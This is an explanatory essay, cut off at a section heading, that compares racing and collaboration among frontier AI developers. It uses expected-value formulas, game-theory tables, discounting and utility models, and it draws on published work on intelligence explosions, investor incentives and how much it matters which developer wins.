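# Whether AI developers should race or collaborate, and how to compare the payoffs

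## What developers are choosing between

A small number of developers build frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence that exists at a given time. Most are companies, but they can also be public or state-backed projects. Many of the people who run these projects expect AI to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Anyone who expects that has to weigh maximising their own chance of being first against maximising the chance that the result is good for everyone.

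Leading companies have spoken in favor of both racing and collaborating. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it" but to make sure that it goes well for the world. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the remark to hold the company to it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a plan that depends on AI that improves itself. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such AI and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

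A developer that tries to win the race can also make a good outcome for the world more likely. Suppose that developer A is careful and developer B is not, so that powerful AI turns out well 80 per cent of the time if A builds it first and 50 per cent of the time if B does. At its present pace A has an even chance of being first, so the chance of a good result is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50, or 65 per cent. If A then buys more computers and raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent without making its AI less safe, the chance of a good result rises to 71 per cent.

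Suppose instead that A gets the same extra speed by skipping tests, which lowers its own chance of a safe result from 80 to 60 per cent. A still wins 70 per cent of the time, but the overall chance of a good result is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50, or 57 per cent, which is lower than if A had not hurried. Hurrying would raise the overall chance only if A's own chance of a safe result stayed above about 71 per cent. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that B will speed up in response.

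Much depends on whether developing AI faster makes it less safe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assume that racing always involves some willingness to trade safety for advantage. They also present the reply from supporters of racing that slowing AI down slows safety work as well, because safety researchers need the most capable systems to study and may soon need them as assistants.

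### The terms, and which of them people dispute

The singularity is the point when AI that improves itself, or does its own research, changes the world faster than people can follow. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. A machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one.

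Writers have since used the word "singularity" for several ideas. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists some of them, including Ray Kurzweil's (technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly) and Vernor Vinge's (a point past which nobody can predict anything). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, keeps the word for its mathematical sense, a curve that climbs to infinity by a finite date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to do that. He shows that AI capabilities could outgrow every exponential curve and still be finite at every date. A singularity in his sense would require the time that each generation of AI takes to produce the next to shrink rapidly towards zero. A developer's choice depends on whether change becomes too fast for people to steer, which could happen with much slower growth than that.

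Whether it will happen is uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think that AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. They name four frictions:

- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
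- Experiments need computing power and data.
- Some research tasks may resist automation.
- Training a large model can take three months or more.

Economists use a quantity, *r*, to compare the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It is above 1 when the workforce outpaces the difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Those are large assumptions. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report a further doubt, that even brilliant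 ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change an economy.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says most readers underestimate how large a change that is. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone point out in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* that other writers use the term for something on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Definitions of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, vary too. The term usually means AI that matches capable people at nearly all mental work, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,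 notes definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10 per cent growth in the world economy. Two developers who both say they are racing to AGI may therefore be trying to build different things.

The interim period starts when one developer takes a commanding lead and ends at the singularity. Markets and governments still work during this period, and the leader can sell what it has built and keep the profit. The post-singularity period is the long time afterwards, when people may share the benefits, a few may keep them, or everyone may lose them. Nobody knows how long the interim period would last. It may barely exist if the lead opens up only after an intelligence explosion has begun, and there will be no interim period if rivals always stay close behind.

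In a good outcome, transformative AI arrives, stays under control or shares human aims, and benefits people broadly. A disaster, such as human extinction, destroys the value of the future for all players, including the winner. Many outcomes fall between these two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they include the case in which some group keeps control of its AI and uses it to dominate everyone else. That group would probably not consider its own victory a disaster. How a developer rates such middle outcomes, especially a rival's victory, largely determines whether it has reason to race.

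### A race to a goal or an arms race

The value of a lead depends on whether AI development is a race to a goal or an arms race, though politicians and executives speak of the "AI race" and the "AI arms race" as if they were the same. A race to a goal ends when the first to arrive takes the prize, so a lead of a few weeks at the end could be worth almost any sacrifice. In an arms race, each side wants to be stronger than the other and there is no endpoint, so a lead of a few weeks gives an advantage only for those weeks.

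Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a goal, and that "there is no GDP race". The only goal they find for an AI race is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, because AI knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept quiet about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was effective, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-printing machines have held leads for decades, but those leads rest on factories and craft knowledge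 that rivals cannot copy from a paper. They argue that a state could win for good only by conquering its competitor, disabling it or frightening it into permanent submission, and few people who talk of winning say that they mean this. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the same point in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asking what the winner has won if a rival reaches AGI a year later.

This view is hardest to defend if AI begins to improve itself. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all result more likely. Arbel and Tokson answer that the rival catches up once its own systems start to improve themselves, unless the returns are exponential. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the outcome depends on pace, since military advantage is relative and other states can keep up if the gains come gradually.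 The record of leaks comes from years of fairly steady progress, so it is weak evidence about months in which a leader might pass through several generations of AI. The competition currently looks like an arms race, but it could become a race to a goal if an intelligence explosion begins.

Developers are hurrying, but that doesn't show whether hurrying benefits them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares developers to cities that each rush to bring a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

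### Expected value, and whose value it is

Options with uncertain results can be compared by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company values a good outcome at 100, or 140 if it also wins, and a disaster at 0. If it holds back, a rival will win and the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent. If it races, it will win, but the chance of a good outcome falls to 70 per cent.

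- Holding back: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- Racing: 0.7 × 140 = 98

If the company counts only its own payoffs, it should race. Humanity gets 100 from a good outcome whoever wins, so holding back scores 90 for humanity and racing scores 70. By that measure, the company should hold back. The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in the payoffs. The company's own result also depends on how it values a disaster. If it assigns a disaster −100 instead of 0, holding back scores 80 and racing scores 68.

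An analysis therefore has to specify which player's payoffs it counts. An investor counts money, mostly over the next few years, and can lose no more than the amount invested. An investor who owns shares in several developers may not care much which of them wins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that Anthropic warned its future shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little there about risks to everyone else. This is not surprising, since securities law focuses on shareholders, but it means that the filing covers only one player's losses.

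A company's payoff includes its survival and standing as well as its profit, and perhaps a mission. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally obliged to balance shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. The people in charge largely decide how to strike that balance. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes earlier remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how far the two interests could diverge. He said that a company that succeeded in building AGI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

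For a state, the payoffs are security and power. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House names global dominance as the aim. A state must also consider the risk of war, which companies leave out of their calculations and which Rendall and colleagues think a race would increase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that a nation gains by racing from the moral claim that it ought to race. The moral claim needs the further premise that this nation's victory would be much better for the world than another's.

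The payoff to humanity as a whole covers the gains and losses of everyone, including future generations. Katja Grace wrote in a 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people. It matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved, and she warned against letting them decide for everyone else.

### Equilibrium and two simple games

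A developer's results depend on luck and on what its rivals choose, and those rivals are also weighing what it will choose. Game theory studies such situations. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can persist even when it is bad for every player.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In it, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and offer each the same deal for testifying against the other.

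| | B stays silent | B testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: 1 year; B: 1 year | A: 3 years; B: goes free |
| **A testifies** | A: goes free; B: 3 years | A: 2 years; B: 2 years |

If B stays silent, A does better to testify, because he goes free. If B testifies, A still does better to testify, because he serves two years instead of three. The same reasoning applies to B, so both testify and serve two years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. Mutual testimony is the only equilibrium. Trust does not help in a single round of the game, because a prisoner who is certain his partner will stay silent still does better to testify.

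The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers here are days of food.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | A: 5; B: 5 | A: 0; B: 3 |
| **A hunts a hare** | A: 3; B: 0 | A: 3; B: 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both hunters go for the stag and one where both go for hares, because each does best by matching the other. Both prefer the stag, and neither gains by cheating if they hunt it together, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone goes hungry. With these numbers, the stag is the better bet only for a hunter who is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will join in.

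A change in the payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that anyone who betrays a silent partner can expect revenge as bad as two years in prison. If both stay silent, each serves only one year, so each prisoner does best to stay silent if the other does. Supporters of racing usually picture AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, and their critics dispute the payoffs.

### The questions in order

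Anyone who has to make this choice, or to judge how someone else made it, needs to settle whose payoffs count and whether a lead could end the contest or would only last a while. The remaining questions build on one another:

1. How much is the private gain of the interim period worth beside the shared benefit of the post-singularity period?
2. How much worse is it if a rival wins and its AI is safe?
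3. How far does racing lower the chance of a good outcome?
4. What will the rival do, and how much does that depend on what the developer does?
5. Under what conditions can rivals keep to a slower pace?
6. Which form of collaboration fits those conditions?
7. How can each side check that the other is keeping its promises?

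## Comparing a short private gain with a long shared benefit

Racing improves a developer's chance of winning, and the winner can make a private gain during the short interim period. If racing also makes AI less safe, it lowers everyone's chance of a shared benefit that could last for a very long time.

Six quantities are enough for a first comparison. Racing raises the developer's chance of winning by *w* and lowers the chance of a good outcome by *d*. The winner gains *b* a year for the *t* years of the interim period. After a good outcome, everyone gains *v* a year for *T* years. A developer that counts only its own payoff should race only if

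*w* × *b* × *t* > *d* × *v* × *T*

The left side is the expected private gain from racing. The right side is the developer's own expected loss of the shared benefit. The break-even loss is the value of *d* that makes the two sides equal:

break-even loss = (*w* × *b* × *t*) ÷ (*v* × *T*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises a developer's chance of winning from 25 to 50 per cent, so *w* is 0.25. The winner gains 100 a year for 5 years. After a good outcome, every developer gains 10 a year for 1,000 years. The expected private gain from racing is 0.25 × 100 × 5 = 125, and the shared benefit is 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. The break-even loss is 125 ÷ 10,000, or 1.25 percentage points. A developer that expects racing to lower the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 78 per cent should therefore hold back, even though the winner's yearly gain is ten times the shared one.

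This result depends on several assumptions:

- The winner keeps its interim gain whatever follows. If a disaster wiped out that gain too, and the chance of a good outcome started at 80 per cent, the break-even loss would fall to just under 1 point.
- A good outcome is worth the same to the developer whoever wins.
- A benefit counts the same whenever it comes, and each extra unit of wealth is worth as much as the last.
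- A disaster counts as zero. A developer that rates it as worse than zero loses more with each point of probability.
- Rivals do not respond. If they speed up as well, *w* shrinks and *d* probably grows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing on both sides of the inequality. They say that *d* is large because racing adds risks that also fall on the winner, and that the private gain is small because building AGI first may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

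The comparison is different for developers as a group. One of them earns the private gain whoever wins, so racing adds nothing to their total, and any fall in the chance of a good outcome is a loss that no gain offsets. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this difference with a model of three competing labs. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower the accumulated hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) for a lab to accept the delay. A reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough if a common rule bound all three labs, but a lab that is racing needs 8.3 per cent. Receiving the payoff later accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 or so comes from the risk of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

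Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs spend half their computing power on research, so the last figure reflects that assumption and is not a measurement. Unlike in the formula above, the labs in this model collect nothing unless the world survives, yet they still race.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, compounded continuously, a gain ten years away counts for 74 per cent of its value and a gain a century away for 5 per cent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) suggests 2 to 4 per cent for a social planner, the imaginary decision-maker economists use to work out what would be best for everyone.

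In the invented example, a discount rate of 3 per cent reduces the interim gain only slightly, from 500 to 464. The shared benefit falls from 10,000 to 287, because most of it lies centuries away. The break-even loss becomes 0.25 × 464 ÷ 287, or about 40 percentage points, so the developer could now justify lowering the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 40 per cent.

| Discount rate per year | Break-even loss in the example |
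|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 points |
| 0.1% | 2 points |
| 1% | 13 points |
| 3% | 40 points |
| 5% | 71 points |
| 10% | more than 100 points |

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which is not unusual for a business investment, the developer would race even if racing turned a certain good outcome into a certain disaster. Discounting also means that the length of the post-singularity period hardly matters. At 3 per cent, a good future that lasts 200 years is worth almost exactly as much as one that lasts 1,000.

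Whether the discount is reasonable depends on why the developer applies it. One reason is impatience, which means caring less about the distant future. A shareholder may do so with their own money, but a social planner who did the same would count a death a century from now as a twentieth of a death today. Another reason is that the future may not arrive. If civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending for reasons unrelated to AI, later benefits should count for less, but the break-even loss rises only to 2 points. The high figures in the table therefore come almost entirely from impatience. If a developer that says it acts for humanity uses a commercial discount rate, it leaves most of humanity's future out of the calculation.

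### When the winner's advantage lasts

In the formula, the private gain ends with the interim period. Suppose instead that the winner keeps a larger share permanently, so that after a good outcome it gets 20 a year and the others get 10. There is no discounting, the chance of a good outcome starts at 80 per cent, and, as before, racing raises the developer's chance of winning from 25 to 50 per cent.

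- Holding back: the expected interim gain is 0.25 × 500, or 125. Afterwards the developer can expect 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10, or 12.5 a year, for 1,000 years with probability 0.8. That is 10,000, and the total is 10,125.
- Racing: the expected interim gain is 250. Afterwards the developer can expect 15 a year for 1,000 years with probability 0.8 − *d*. The total is 250 + 15,000 × (0.8 − *d*).

The two are equal when *d* is about 14 percentage points, more than ten times the break-even loss in the original example. The interim gain contributes almost nothing to this figure, which would still be 13.3 points without it. If the losers got nothing after a good outcome, the break-even loss would be about 41 points, because a developer that doubles its chance of winning could then accept losing nearly half the probability of a good outcome.

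Models of AI races differ in how much of the final benefit the loser shares. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a player that wins safely gets 1 and a player that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. The invented case with payoffs of 20 and 10 corresponds to a *W* of one half. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives whoever is ahead a small benefit in each round and gives the winner a far larger final prize, so both gains are private. Players have much stronger reasons to race in that kind of model than in one where everyone shares the final prize.

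Anyone who argues for collaboration because the shared future is long must also argue that the winner of a race would share that future. Otherwise the winner's extra share would last just as long, so the length of the future would not favor collaboration.

### Diminishing returns to wealth

A second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first. Economists model this with a utility function, which converts wealth into well-being, and a number that sets how sharply the function curves. When this number is 0, every dollar adds the same amount of well-being. At 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a fixed limit.

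The bend weakens the case for racing when the prize is a larger share of a rich world. In the case where the winner gets 20 a year and the others get 10, assume that life is barely worth living at 1, and ignore the interim gain. The break-even loss is 13 points if every unit counts equally, 5 points with logarithmic utility, and 1 point with a bend of 2. It falls because a loser with 10 already has most of the value of a good outcome, and a disaster would take all of that away.

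Diminishing returns matter just as much when society decides how much danger to accept for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. Both numbers are illustrative. His starting point is that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption per person. In his model, society should keep using the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. The figure of ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

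With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a bend of 2, the value of life rises faster as people get richer, so society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2 per cent a year, society should not use it at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones also finds that, with a bend of 2, a singularity that delivered infinite consumption at once would justify a risk of only 7 per cent.

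Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about an AI that takes over running the economy. The AI either wipes out humanity immediately or raises growth from 1.75 per cent to as much as 40 per cent a year. The table gives the largest extinction risk their social planner would accept for 30 per cent growth, at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| Bend of the utility function | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
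|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The bottom two rows are hard to believe. The results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living, and with a bend of 1.5 that makes a year of life worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Jones uses a multiple of six, based on what people pay to avoid danger, so his 2 to 5 per cent for growth of 10 per cent is a better guide. In both studies the answer changes enormously as the bend passes 1, and Growiec and Prettner report that most empirical estimates for individuals are above 1.

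Patience can also make a planner accept a greater risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 34 per cent risk of immediate extinction at a discount rate of 5 per cent and a 69 per cent risk at a rate of 1 per cent. The benefits of growth come after the danger, so a patient planner gives them more weight. If extinction is certain but delayed, patience makes the planner more cautious. With a bend of 1.5, the planner would accept extinction after 118 years at a rate of 5 per cent, but would insist on 613 years at a rate of 1 per cent.

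These calculations are for society as a whole, and the people who run AI companies may have different preferences. Growiec and Prettner suspect, based on the careers of political leaders and heads of AI laboratories, that such people are unusually tolerant of existential risk. Wealth ought to make those who run AI companies cautious, because they have little to gain from more consumption. But a founder may also want money for the influence it buys, and influence over the future may not have diminishing returns.

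### When very large numbers decide everything

The 1,000 years in the example could as easily be 100 or a million. Without discounting, the break-even loss is 12.5 percentage points for a future of 100 years, 1.25 points for 1,000 years, and about one chance in 80,000 for a million years. Nobody can estimate one company's effect on the chance of a good outcome that precisely. With a future that long, the decision depends only on whether racing raises or lowers that chance, however slightly.

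The argument for collaborating relies on the enormous size of the future, which is a weakness as well as a strength. A developer that believes its own victory would make the world safer by one part in 80,000 can use the same future to justify almost any private sacrifice or aggressive step to win. The size of the future makes both racing and collaborating more urgent, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

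Infinite values are a more serious problem. With a bend of 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, Growiec and Prettner find that the future is infinitely valuable with or without transformative AI, so their method cannot compare the two. Jones finds that if well-being has no ceiling, a singularity with infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He calls this result unappealing, and it is part of why he prefers utility functions with a ceiling.

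However, a ceiling on well-being in any one year does not limit the number of years. A developer can check how much its conclusion depends on a long future by trying several lengths. With 100 years, the original example still gives a break-even loss of 12.5 points, so a developer that expects to lose 20 points by racing should hold back under any of the three figures. One that expects to lose 5 points has a case for holding back only if it counts benefits beyond those 100 years.

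### Counting only the people alive now

Most of the value in a very long future belongs to people who do not yet exist. On a person-affecting view of ethics, an action is good or bad only if it is good or bad for particular people, and a common form of the view counts only people who already exist. Bostrom (2026) adopts this view for the sake of analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to arrive.

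He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well and cures ageing, people would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

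If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Jones finds the same effect with less extreme numbers. With a bend of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction from about 5 to 29 per cent. Longer life is not subject to the diminishing returns of wealth, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a disaster. This comparison treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people consider the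 first much worse. Someone who agrees should accept less risk than either author's figures allow.

Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Developers usually choose between launching sooner and launching later, and he has a separate model for that. Waiting has a cost, since the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. It also has a benefit, because safety research lowers the risk of disaster by some fraction each year. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk of disaster falls, the best time to launch is when that risk has come down to

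(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already lower than that, waiting causes more deaths than it prevents. The formula gives these waiting times for different starting risks and speeds of safety progress.

| Risk of disaster today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
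| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

These percentages are fractions of the remaining risk, so a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent in a year becomes 45 per cent. When safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little while people go on dying, so launching at once is usually best. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high.

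Discounting strengthens the case for racing, but in Bostrom's basic model it lengthens the best wait before launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, discounting at 3 per cent a year increases the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. Discounting gives more weight to whatever comes soonest, which is the winner's income in the race but, in Bostrom's model, the ordinary life that people would lose if the launch went wrong. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the better life to start sooner. Bostrom also tries diminishing returns to years of life, which lengthen the waits somewhat.

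His more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from the time between its completion and its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can test the real system and use it as an assistant. In many versions of the model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully.

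This supports speed more strongly than it supports racing. Suppose the risk of disaster would be 20 per cent anyway and there is no discounting. On Bostrom's figures for life expectancy, it would be worth the average person alive today accepting about 1.9 extra percentage points of risk to get superintelligence one year sooner, or about 9 points to get it five years sooner. A race that gained two years but added 10 points of risk would be a bad choice even for people who care nothing about future generations. The comparison also depends on who is deciding, because old and sick people have more to gain from speed than young and healthy people.

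Racing also threatens the pause. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead working on safety, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. A company with rivals that close may not have time for the pause his model favours, and a company that raced to AGI to exploit its lead has little reason to give it up.

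Bostrom does not recommend a policy based on his models. He leaves out future generations, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire, such as by driving research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. Counting future generations can reverse the models' conclusion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely, because centuries are a small part of a very long future. Much of the disagreement over speed is therefore about whether to count people who may never exist.

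### What investors leave out

Developers depend on investors, and investors may have reason to ignore the period after a singularity. The economist James Miller made this argument in 2012 in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*. He wrote that a business that built AGI could earn trillions, but it might also bring about a singularity that destroyed the value of money. He thought this would push the business towards choices that are bad for society.

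He explained the reasoning to Muehlhauser in the interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. In his simplified account, an attempt to build AGI has three possible results. "Unsuccessful" means investors lose their money, and "Riches" means they become extremely wealthy. "Foom" is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a sudden intelligence explosion. Miller uses it for any result in which money soon loses its value, whether because AI has ended scarcity or because it has killed everyone.

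Miller compares the investor to someone offered a bet on whether a huge asteroid will hit the Earth. The person should bet everything that it will miss, because the bet pays if it does, and losing won't matter if everyone is dead. An investor can treat Foom the same way, since no other investment would do better if it happened.

Investors who ignore Foom can find a more dangerous company more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe plan has a 10 per cent chance of returning $5 for each dollar invested and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 50 cents on the dollar, so investors refuse. A reckless plan has the same 10 per cent chance of success, a 10 per cent chance of ordinary failure and an 80 per cent chance of Foom. An investor who ignores Foom counts only the first two outcomes, which are equally likely, and so expects a return of $2.50. The reckless plan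 is no more likely to succeed than the safe one. It looks better because Foom, which the investor does not count, has replaced most of the ordinary failures.

Muehlhauser objected that, unlike with the asteroid, investors can do something about this danger by refusing to fund it. Miller replied with a story about a mine that contains mithril, a precious metal in Tolkien's novels, and might also contain a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation if woken. The mine's owner tells each investor that others will pay if this one refuses, and that someone else will eventually dig even if this mine closes. The investor therefore faces the same risk either way and may as well take a share of the mithril. Miller's point is that self-interested investors consider how much their own money changes the chance that the company will destroy the world, rather than how large that chance is, and for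 most of them the change is close to zero.

In terms of the break-even formula, Miller gives two reasons why the right side could be zero. If an investor counts only money, and money is worthless after the singularity, then *v* is zero. If the investor's own contribution makes no difference to the danger, then *d* is zero. In either case, any private gain is worth pursuing.

The economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic but not his assumptions, which he called "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined one company building the entire system in one go and succeeding too quickly for anyone else to react. Hanson expected many firms to compete, each improving a small part of the product. Miller replied that Hanson gives an intelligence explosion a very low probability, and agreed that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who considers one unlikely enough. Miller still thought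 there was a significant chance that an AGI could go from human level to vastly smarter within days. He conceded that such a jump would be unlike any past technology, which counts in Hanson's favour.

The industry that has developed since then looks more like Hanson's scenario, with several closely matched companies and frequent new releases. That weakens the part of Miller's argument in which money suddenly loses its value. The part about the investor's own contribution still holds, because someone who owns a ten-thousandth of a company cannot noticeably change what it does, whether AI improves over days or decades.

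The small investor's reasoning is much less convincing for people with real control. Hanson pointed out that controlling shareholders, who manage most private firms, would probably consider outcomes in which money loses its value, because they care about more than the share price. A leading developer is in a similar position. If its speed affects how fast its rivals move or how much care it takes itself, then its *d* is not zero, and the small investor's reasoning does not apply to it. The danger is greater when a developer with dispersed owners treats their financial return as its only goal, because each owner reasons as though nobody can change the outcome, even though the company can.

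### Who first made the comparison

The comparison between a short private gain and a long shared benefit has no clear single origin. Its parts appeared separately, and people may have combined them on early singularity forums before anyone did in print. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered the argument that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to slow AI down, and looked for ways in which intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

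Shulman and Armstrong (2011) came closer to this comparison. They observed that an accidental AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to a few. They called this a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma. They also wrote that extinction would deny future generations their existence. Their paper contains everything needed for the comparison, but it contrasts the few with the many and does not compare a short period with a long one. Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses races and the benefits of collaboration.

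Shulman and Armstrong also recognized that the private gain might not be short. A country with sole control of an intelligence explosion could use it to make its position permanent, and they named lasting totalitarianism as one possible result.

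## Judging how much it matters who wins

The argument for collaborating assumes that a good outcome is worth about the same to a developer no matter who wins. But a rival's victory could be worse than the developer's own, either because the rival might be careless, which makes a disaster more likely, or because it might build its AI safely and then use it in ways the developer would hate. Enmity measures only the second concern. It is 0 if a rival's safe success is as good for the developer as its own, and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

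Arguments for racing often treat a rival's victory as equivalent to losing control of the AI. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. American leaders consider China building it as bad as losing control, even if China's AI is safe, so they build.

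This reasoning sets enmity at 1. Suppose instead that the Chinese project also has a 10 per cent risk of disaster and that enmity is *e*. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a world where nobody builds superintelligence counts as no loss, holding back has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × *e*). That is worse than the expected loss of 0.1 from building only if enmity is above 0.44. If the Chinese project had a 50 per cent risk of disaster, holding back would be worse at any enmity above zero.

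People facing similar stakes have chosen very different values for *e*. The physicist Arthur Compton said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an enmity of 1 or higher. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it.

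### Careful and careless developers

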